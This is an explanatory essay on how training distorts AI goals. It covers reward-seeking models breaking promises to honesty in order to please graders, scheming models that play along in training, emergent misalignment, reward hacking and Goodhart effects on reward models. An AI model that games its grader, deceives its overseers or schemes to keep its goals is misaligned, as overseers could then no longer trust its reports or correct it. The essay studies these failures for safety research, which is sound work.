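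In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The late version broke it 87 percent of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

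The growing gap is what a directed pressure would produce, and here the pressure came from ordinary training for capabilities. But this was only one training run, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also found that training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In that case people chose the pressure deliberately, but they aimed it at cheating and not at a general goal of pleasing graders.

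### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on matched control data did not have this effect. Noise would be a poor explanation, because random damage to a model should produce many kinds of errors rather than consistently malicious answers.

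Later work has made the effect look less mysterious. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used only the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw harmful answers. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the centre of the training data in activation space. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

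The format of the data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent.

Earlier researchers had reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. Li and colleagues found this only among datasets of similar format. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. Defenders may have no single direction to guard, and a list of sensitive directions based on one dataset may miss the ones that matter for another.

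Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but doubt it is robust. They trained one Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and more risky advice could not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A standard test of compliance with harmful requests also showed little change, so the misalignment mainly affected answers to innocent questions.

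These findings weaken the idea that narrow training flips a model's whole goal from good to evil. They also support the view that training pushes goals in a particular direction rather than at random. If length and format can change the outcome this much, that direction depends on properties of the data that the people preparing it may not have thought about.

### The pull back towards the target

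Training can also push goals in a helpful direction, as alignment training is meant to do. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure and extended beyond the subjects used in training, which is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment.

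A fairly weak pull towards the target is enough to limit the error that builds up from repeated pushes in one direction. In the earlier example, 10,000 sideways steps of 0.001 in one direction lowered the alignment of a goal of length 1 to about 0.1. Suppose each step of alignment training also removes 1 percent of the existing sideways error. The error stops growing when 1 percent of it equals 0.001, which happens at 0.1, and the alignment settles at 0.995. With independent random steps of the same length, the error is smaller and settles at about 0.007.

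Alignment training corrects only errors that affect the score. If raters like flattering answers, it pushes the model towards flattery. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model seeks reward, training against its bad behaviour may only teach it what graders reward in that setting, without changing its preferences. Adding more varied examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as an aligned model on all of them.

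### Goals that reward cannot tell apart

The extreme case is a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues' method would detect a schemer's interest in the grader but not the goal behind it, because they count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means. Any model that plays along for strategic reasons can earn the same reward, whether its final goal is to make paperclips or staples. The reward therefore has no slope among such goals, so training exerts no pull back towards the target.

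In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that once a model is gaming its training, the content of its long-term goal seems free to "float around". The goal could also change under other influences of training, such as regularization, which penalizes large weights or other kinds of complexity. The only limit is that the goal must still give the model a reason to scheme.

Even when nothing else in training acts on a goal, regularization pushes its weights in a consistent direction, toward zero. If regularization shrinks every weight by 0.01 percent per step, a weight that nothing else sustains falls to about 37 percent of its original size after 10,000 steps. The parts of a goal that need weights of their own would fade, while parts that rely on weights the model also needs for its tasks would survive. This drift would favour simple goals.

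The way a model's goal drifts affects whether scheming makes sense for it. Carlsmith points out that a paperclip-maximizer that expects training to turn it into a staple-maximizer gains little by playing along. It has a reason to do so only if its future goal will be similar enough to its present one. Suppose, for illustration, that the model requires an alignment of at least 0.9 between the two, and that each training step moves a goal of length 1 by 0.001. If the steps were random and independent, the goal would reach that limit after about 235,000 of them, compared with 484 if every step pushed in the same direction, at right angles to the original goal. A schemer could therefore keep its goal through a long training run if the changes were random, but directed pressure could soon remove its reason to scheme, or replace its goal with another that also motivates scheming.

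Some researchers expect simplicity to matter from the outset. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about how good behaviour now serves some further end. A schemer has to do that reasoning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put much simpler agents through more than 100 training sequences, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as a driver of the results. If this holds for language models, salient features would influence which goal a model learns among those that score equally well in training.

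One way to test whether training pushes goals at random is to repeat a run many times from the same starting point and see whether the final goals cluster, which would mean something is shaping them, or scatter, which would mean chance plays a large part. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a similar toy project. A small Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same prompts in the same order. Before training, the model always denied having feelings. After training, it claimed to have them in some runs, produced word salad in others, and in others gave itself perfect marks for announcing a perfect answer.

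The scatter suggests that each run's direction was random. But once a model happened to reward some style of answer, training made that style more common, and the model could reward it again. A run's direction can thus be random at first and then stay steady, so the changes would look like noise across runs but like directed pressure within a single run. However, Zhong's model was changing its own reward during training, which is different from a fixed reward that doesn't depend on the goal. It is unknown whether a schemer's goal would scatter in the same way.

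## Small errors in a value function: the worst one and a typical one

The harm from a disturbed goal depends on both how training changes the goal and which outcomes the system then chooses. If an agent picks the outcome its value function rates highest, an error in a single entry can lead it to choose a very bad one. Cross and colleagues prove that value functions with disastrous errors can pass very strict tests, but their proofs concern the worst error a test allows. A typical error may be much milder or nearly as bad, depending on the number of outcomes and how the error is spread over them.

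### One wrong value at a railway junction

In Cross and colleagues' example, an AI agent controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. A train that turns loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

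The agent values three of the four outcomes correctly, and it chooses the crash.

No other error in a single entry could do more damage. Suppose instead that one of the four outcomes, picked at random, gets a random value between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the crash only if the crash is the outcome picked (1 chance in 4) and its new value is above 0.9 (1 chance in 10), which happens 2.5 percent of the time. More often, "both straight" drops below 0.7 and the agent needlessly makes train 2 turn. On average, the human value of the agent's choice falls from 0.9 to 0.825, a loss of 0.075, which is a twelfth of the 0.9 lost with the worst error.

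As a vector, however, the crash error is large. Adding the same amount to every value changes no choices, so we subtract each column's average before comparing them. The alignment between the two columns is then −0.13. With 10,000 outcomes, the same error would barely change the alignment. If human values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, raising the agent's value for the worst outcome to 1 still makes the agent choose it, even though the alignment is 0.999.

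### What counts as a catastrophe

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent until its value function passes a test of resemblance to the human one (a "proxy condition") and then deploy the agent. They model what happens next with an optimizer, a rule that takes a value function, a starting probability for each state of the world and a number k for optimizing power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the average value to the agent never falls, and the probability concentrates on the states the agent values most.

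One such rule multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the four railway outcomes start equally likely and the agent has the faulty values, the crash has a probability of 70 percent at k = 10 and more than 99.99 percent at k = 100.

A proxy is catastrophic if the average human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer the agent uses. In a partial catastrophe, the average ends up at or below some chosen level η. The definition is strict because it requires harm from every optimizer. If humans gave "both straight" a perfect 1, the crash would only tie with it, and an optimizer that broke the tie in favor of "both straight" would avoid the crash.

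In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states and the test limits the share of states on which the agent and humans disagree. If humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one wrong value. As in the railway example, the proof constructs this proxy by giving the worst state a perfect value of 1. Only a test that allows no errors would exclude it. Such a test would have to check every state, and a junction with 20 two-way switches has more than a million.

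A test can exclude a catastrophic proxy more easily when humans rate some states as perfect. If humans also use at least three different values, such a proxy has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one. With 500 perfect states out of 10,000, that takes 501 errors, so a test that limits disagreement to 5 percent would exclude it.

### Random errors among 10,000 outcomes

Random errors look mild at the junction because it has so few outcomes. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 outcomes, the best is worth 0.9 to humans, and 100 of the agent's values are replaced with random numbers between 0 and 1. Each new value has a 10 percent chance of beating 0.9. The chance that none does is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so one of the altered outcomes almost certainly ranks first.

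The agent ranked that outcome first by luck, so its human value could be anything. If the outcomes' human values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, it has an average human value of 0.45. The agent therefore loses half the attainable value on average, even though 99 percent of its values are correct and its alignment is still about 0.989.

The number of wrong values matters more here than their share. With 22 random values among the 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that one of them ranks first. The distance between the best outcome's value and the top of the scale also matters. If the best outcome were worth 0.999, the chance that any of 100 random values exceeded it would be less than 10 percent.

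Random errors in a goal vector largely cancel when the agent adds up an outcome's features, so they typically shift its score very little. Suppose the agent scores each outcome by a weighted sum of 10,000 features, and the weights and each outcome's list of features are vectors of length 1. Adding a random vector of length 0.1 to the weights typically shifts an outcome's score by 0.001. By the earlier formula for many unrelated scores, even the most shifted of 10,000 outcomes moves by only about 0.004, so an outcome can overtake the best one only if it was already nearly as good. If each outcome's score instead has its own independent error, there is no such cancellation, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring outcome tends to pick one with a large error in its favour.

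Independent errors must still be large to do this much harm. If the same total squared error were spread over all 10,000 outcomes, as random shifts of about 0.04 each, the agent's choice would typically be worth about 0.89 to humans.

### A spike that random tests miss

Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. An agent passes the test if it rarely disagrees with humans by more than a set tolerance on randomly sampled states. A catastrophic proxy can pass no matter how small the tolerance is or how rare the disagreements must be.

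The proof starts from the human value function and trims its extremes slightly, so that every state is worth more than 0 and less than 1. It then adds a cone-shaped spike that rises to exactly 1 at the state humans consider worst, so the agent values that state above all others. A second spike, down to 0 at some other state, keeps the function on the required scale. Outside the spikes, the agent's value function stays within the tolerance of the human one, and narrowing the spikes makes a random sample less likely to land in one.

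In high dimensions, the spike doesn't need to be narrow. In 100 dimensions, a spike of radius 0.5 at the centre of the cube reaches all its faces but fills only about 2 parts in 10⁷⁰ of its volume. Random testing would therefore be unreliable even if value functions had to change gradually. Including the worst state in the test helps little. If there is only one worst state, this rules out a total catastrophe, but the spike can be right beside that state, where human value is barely above 0.

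A limit on the largest error would help. If the agent's values were within 0.05 of human values everywhere, its choice could be at most 0.1 worse than the best outcome, because it could overvalue its choice by 0.05 and undervalue the best outcome by the same amount. But guaranteeing such a limit seems infeasible, because a change in a tiny region can raise the largest error from 0 to 1, and a tester would have to check everywhere to rule out such a change.

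Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved a more hopeful result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which studies models that learn to score a system's behaviour. If such a reward model has a low enough average error on test data, the system is guaranteed to do nearly as well as it could. But for any fixed level of average error, some realistic sets of data still allow it to do badly. In the railway example, if crashes make up 1 in 1,000 test cases, an average error of 0.00005 means that the error on crashes is at most 0.05. If they make up one in a million, the same average allows any error on crashes. Fluri and colleagues attribute most of the problem to a shift in the data, since an agent that optimizes its reward may seek out situations that were rare in the test.

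### The right attributes at the wrong rates

Even an agent that wants more of everything humans want can trade one thing for another at the wrong rate. In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, cheaper ingredients let the restaurant serve more meals but leave customers less satisfied. The best available combinations form a frontier, along which the restaurant can increase one only by reducing the other.

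They prove that, as long as the attributes can't grow without limit, every point on this frontier is the favourite of some agent that cares about both attributes, including the far end, where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. To prove this, they construct a surface of outcomes that the agent values equally and that touches the feasible outcomes only at the chosen point.

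The loss from a wrong rate depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose two attributes a and b are worth 2a + b to humans and a + 2b to the agent, which gives an alignment of 0.8. If the frontier is the quarter circle a² + b² = 1, the agent's choice is worth 80 percent of the best available to humans, which equals the alignment. If the frontier is the straight line a + b = 1, the agent chooses b = 1 when a = 1 is best for humans, and its choice is worth only 50 percent of the best.

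The test puts no limit on how wrong the rates can be, so this theorem doesn't show that small errors in them are dangerous. A total catastrophe also requires a feasible region whose shape Cross and colleagues themselves consider rather unnatural.

### Leaving something out

The restaurant model builds on *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which studies agents whose objective leaves out some of what people care about. In the paper's example, a service that recommends content should serve four aims: advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers tell the system to maximize the first two because those are the easiest to measure.

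If no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of the first two attributes and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. The system therefore gets 71 percent of the best total, which again equals the alignment between its weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and the intended ones (1, 1, 1, 1). Noise in the weights would reduce the total by the same amount if it left the same alignment and no negative weights.

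Omitting attributes from an objective does more harm than adding noise to it when those attributes can fall much further. An omitted attribute has zero weight, so an agent will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain elsewhere, whereas small random noise almost never reduces a weight to exactly zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes human value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, a condition they call compactness. Their result covers every objective that leaves something out, even if the omission wasn't chosen to cause harm.

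In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. Suppose value is happiness plus beauty, and an agent with limited resources maximizes happiness alone, reaching a happiness of about 4.25 with no beauty. Compactness holds here, but whether the total falls depends on the starting point. If the world starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is therefore too weak to guarantee that optimization makes things worse than they were. It is too strong because it excludes any value function with a lowest possible level, even though incomplete objectives can cause the same failure there.

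Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse world than today's. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible worlds keep some omitted feature above its minimum. The agent then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present. Both results describe the long run and do not show how soon the damage comes.

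Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly replace the objective with one covering the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. Neth replies that choosing those attributes requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure originally.

### How likely a bad proxy is

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. They call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict.

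One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to assume a simplicity prior, which treats a function as more likely if a shorter computer program can describe it. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post, shows that this can give almost any answer, because a program's length depends on the programming language. For example, a language could output the same catastrophic function for every program except those that begin with ten zeros, which it would run normally. A random program in this language produces the catastrophic function at least 99.9 percent of the time. If the built-in function is harmless instead, the probability of a catastrophe is below 0.1 percent. A reader of the post also doubted that learned values would be simple, since they reflect an enormous amount of training data.

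Experiments on a related problem suggest that typical errors have mild effects. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is about systems that use a model of human behaviour to infer what people want from what they do. An arbitrarily small error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but only if the error is constructed rather adversarially. In experiments with several human biases, the inferred reward consistently became more accurate as the model of behaviour did.

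*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an ordinary error can also be disastrous. An assistant that sees someone eating vegetables for their health could conclude that they enjoy vegetables, though they may dislike the taste. The paper's example has three states: a common state worth 0, an unpleasant means worth −1 and a valuable end. Suppose the end is worth 20 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to get from the common state to the means. The means leads to the end, which leads back to the common state. Going round this loop earns people about 0.19 per step.

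Now suppose the agent has learned a value of 1 for the means, because people are willing to go through it. Staying there gives it 1 per step, while going round the loop gives about 0.21, so it never moves on to the end. People get −1 per step, the worst possible result. Yet the error's relative size is only 0.1, and the alignment is 0.995.

In such a small world, a random error of the same length would also trap the agent about 29 percent of the time. The mistaken value placed on the means is more worrying because it is systematic. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning rewards produces this kind of error when people's choices reflect the benefits they expect later, so it can recur wherever developers use that method. Their proof that it leads to the worst result covers only the three-state example, though they expect the same problem in more complex settings.

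### A flipped sign

Putting a minus sign in front of a value function is a tiny change to the text, as described earlier, but it changes the function by twice its own size. Random noise that large almost never reverses a goal, but one mistyped character in computer code can.

A similar bug came close to the worst case by accident in an OpenAI experiment that trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a positive, happy tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model still wrote naturally but was optimized for the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly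 learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

Training data may also be able to reverse preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examines how reward models' preferences invert after fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance. The language models trained on the same pairs were all far less vulnerable.

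A reward model's last layer combines its activations into one score, so flipping the signs of the weights in that layer can reverse every preference. If the layer holds 4,096 of the model's 8 billion weights and all the weights are of similar size, the flip changes the weights by about 0.14% of their overall magnitude and the value function by 200% of its own.

A complete reversal is easy to detect because it gets every comparison wrong. Anyone who had read a few samples during OpenAI's run would have seen the problem. Inflating the value of one outcome among 10,000 is a far smaller error, but a check of 100 random outcomes would miss it 99 percent of the time.

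## How searching for the best outcome magnifies errors in a goal

A random error in a goal can do far more harm than you would expect from its size if the agent searches hard for the best plan. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the error inflates its score. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one where the error is large and positive, even though nobody put the error there on purpose.

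### A million options

Suppose an agent chooses among a million plans. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the best plan is worth about 4.86. The agent sees only each plan's score, which is the plan's true value plus an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. It picks the plan with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.118, so the top score is about 1.118 × 4.86, which is 5.44. On average, 1/(1 + 0.25) of a score, or 80 percent, is true value and the rest is error, so the chosen plan is worth about 4.35 and its error is about 1.09. The errors average zero over all the plans, but the search has selected a plan whose error is more than two standard deviations above zero.

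In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value will on average get less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Here the agent expects 5.44 and gets 4.35.

The loss here is small. The chosen plan is worth 89 percent of the best, and only about seven of the million plans are better. The exact factor is 1/√(1 + 0.25), which is also the alignment that remains after adding random noise half as long as the perfect goal. This factor doesn't depend on the number of plans, so searching more of them still leads to a better choice. With only 100 plans, the chosen one would be worth about 2.24.

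Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average, and shrinking the less reliable ones more. If every error has the same spread, this corrects the value the agent expects but doesn't change which plan it chooses. Shrinking matters more when some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the million plans have errors with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5. Without shrinking, the top score almost always belongs to one of these, and the chosen plan is worth only about 2.1. An agent that multiplies the noisy scores by 0.2 and the others by 0.8 gets about 4.2. But it has to know which scores are noisy. If it treats some noisy scores as reliable, a wide search will tend to choose one of those plans.

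### Regressional and extremal errors

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. The million-option example is the regressional form, in which selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in it. They call this form unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top of its range.

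In the extremal form, the search reaches situations unlike those in which the measure was accurate. Suppose a writing assistant learns from answers containing between 0 and 1 units of praise, and the true value of x units is x − 0.1x². Within that range, the rule "value equals x" is off by at most 0.1. The best answer has 5 units and is worth 2.5. An assistant that follows the rule and can include up to 20 units will include all 20, producing an answer worth −20. Manheim and Garrabrant note that machine-learning systems often make this mistake when they fit too simple a curve. The relationship between the measure and the true value can also change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to measure.

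In the other two forms, acting on the measure breaks its causal link to the goal, or another agent with different aims exploits the measure. Regressional and extremal errors require only a search and an imperfect score. From ordinary cases, a tester could estimate the spread of regressional noise if the noise is well behaved, but could not observe the assistant's worst extremal error, because it lies outside the range anyone has sampled.

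### When the errors have heavy tails

The mild result depends on the bell curve, in which an error of 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of 4. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the errors keep the standard deviation of 0.5 but follow a heavy-tailed distribution (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), in which doubling an extreme error makes it only about eight times rarer. The largest error among a million plans is then typically about 34, seven times the value of the best plan. The agent almost always picks a plan with an error of this size, regardless of the plan's value.

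| Number of plans | Value of the best plan | Value of the chosen plan, bell-curve errors | Value of the chosen plan, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | about 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | about 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.44 | about 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | about 0.1 |

In the last column, more searching makes the outcome worse. The correlation between score and value is 0.894 for both kinds of error, so a tester who measured only the correlation would see no difference. A tester who checked typical plans would even prefer the heavy-tailed score, because half of its errors are below 0.22, compared with 0.34 for the bell curve. Correlation therefore predicts how much value a search will lose only if the errors have no heavy tail.

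*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on this model, explains the difference by comparing the most likely ways to reach a high total. If two people have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, since one ordinary person and one giant would be a much rarer pair. If two people have a combined wealth of 100 billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Value and bell-curve error combine like heights, so a high score usually contains a good deal of both. Heavy-tailed error behaves like wealth and makes up nearly all of a high score. If true value has the heavier tail instead, the chosen plan's score will come almost entirely from value.

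An adversary would still do more damage, because it would pick the worst plan, worth −4.86, while the plan chosen because of a heavy-tailed error is about as good as a random one. How harmful that is depends on what a random plan is like. A random answer from a chatbot is an ordinary answer. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that capable plans have different outcomes. A robot taking random actions falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function. They assume that most possible outcomes are worth far less than the present one, so a plan chosen without regard to human values would be catastrophic, though not the worst possible.

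### What a penalty for straying can and can't prevent

Developers often train a reward model on people's judgments of answers, then train a language model to score highly on it. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. If true value is light-tailed, meaning that its extremes are at least exponentially rare, the average true value hardly changes.

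Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, as above, and a trained model gives answers with errors above one million in one case out of 100,000 but otherwise behaves as before. Those errors average about 1.5 million, so they raise the average reward by 15. The divergence is only about 0.0003, because such answers are very rare in the original model but not exponentially rare. A change this small can raise the average true value by at most about 0.03. With bell-curve errors, raising the average error by 15 would take a divergence of at least 450.

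By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that average true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided that errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and that true value has no upper limit. They prove similar results for a system that accepts any option scoring above a high threshold.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that a bad model exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, and then true value might grow too. They also point out that a bounded reward removes the problem, but bounding the reward can create another. For example, a trading agent whose rewards are capped has no incentive to limit a loss that is already huge.

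Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed errors. One, with 1.4 billion weights, gave 30,000 strings of random tokens scores that roughly followed a bell curve. Starling 7B-alpha's scores did the same for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores on random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2 points above a typical text. Making the Llama model produce that string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02. Because the model was so unlikely to write it, this would take a divergence of 13.35 from the original model, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million answers.

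This is decent evidence against tails like the one in the table, because a sample of 16,000 from that distribution would typically include an error of 8 or 9, which would stand out. It is much weaker evidence against isolated errors. If one text in a million received a score of 1,000, the sample would have a 98 percent chance of missing it, and the automated search might miss it too. Kwa and colleagues also measured the rewards, not the errors, though they consider it unlikely that the errors could be heavy-tailed when the rewards are light-tailed.

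More recent work has similar findings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, so its experiments had to make the tails heavier artificially. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate how heavy the tail is for each prompt and select answers more cautiously when it is heavy, which worked better than treating every prompt alike. However, they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to a fixed maximum, which is a different property from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

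### Errors that depend on value

Even light-tailed errors can keep a search from finding the best options if the errors depend on the options' true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, options with a true value between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But among a million options, the highest score is close to 10 and belongs to a mediocre option worth about 0.5, while the excellent options are scored accurately, at less than 5. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the chosen option's true value under unlimited selection. The limit appears to be 1, but with either limit the search doesn't reach the best options.

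In practice, an evaluator's error is probably not independent of a plan's value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that ambitious plans will vary more in value and be harder to evaluate. It also shows that the chosen plan is on average no worse than a random one when error and value are independent, but can be worse when they are not, even if the evaluator is unbiased.

Kwa and colleagues' results conflict with an earlier measurement. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger "gold" model, which stood in for human preferences. As they optimized harder against a small model, the gold score rose and then fell. Light-tailed errors can't produce a fall if they are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors may not be independent, because text with very high errors may have features that people dislike. They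 also allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### Recent measurements of over-optimization

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and the reward models they trained on its judgments had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers, then picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

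They also derived a limit on how much true value any such selection can gain when answers' true values are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

Here K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of a million gives a K of about 12.8, so for σ = 1 the first limit is 5.06, slightly above the 4.86 in the earlier example. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. Once K passes the second limit, more searching can't add value, no matter how the developers fit the reward model.

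In the experiments, the highest gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, which increases by only 40 percent when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among independent bell-curve values, which is close to the mild case in the table.

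That conclusion covers only the best point on each curve, because Aouad and colleagues chose the number of answers that gave the highest gold score. Their formula doesn't describe the decline beyond that point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall for standard selection, but steady improvement for a more pessimistic rule. Earlier work had attributed the fall to answers unlike those the reward model trained on, which would make the fall extremal.

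*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives four possible patterns for true reward as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that error matters when it is larger for the answers that selection favours, since an equal error in every score changes no choices. The paper cites a case in which an automated search for better prompts raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23 to 80 percent. The new prompt had led the model to copy the expected vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

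Developers can correct errors by collecting new judgments of the answers the search finds. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

### Following a slope

In all these examples, search means drawing many options and keeping the best. Training and many planning methods instead follow the slope of the score uphill. Scott Garrabrant asked whether this kind of search might damage a goal more than sampling does, even when both reach the same score.

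Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague tested this with small neural networks. One network, trained on 1,023 random points to make it irregular, represented the true goal. A second network, the proxy, learned to imitate the first from 50 points. The researchers drew a million random points, recorded their scores, and then moved each point uphill on the proxy for 50 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the moved points consistently scored lower on the true goal than unmoved points with nearly the same proxy score.

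Training the proxy to match the true goal's slope at the sampled points, instead of its value, reversed the result. Points found by climbing were clearly better on the true goal than random points with the same proxy score. This is because climbing a proxy with accurate slopes also improves the true goal, whereas a proxy with accurate values at 50 points may slope in the wrong directions between them.

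This was an informal test on tiny networks, so it doesn't establish a general law. It does show that interpreting a score requires knowing how the search found it. Climbing can also be safer than random sampling if the proxy's worst errors are narrow, isolated peaks, because a climber starting at a random point will usually end up on a broader hill. But if those peaks have wide bases, a climber will find them far more often than a random sampler would.

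### Whether an agent has to look for its own errors

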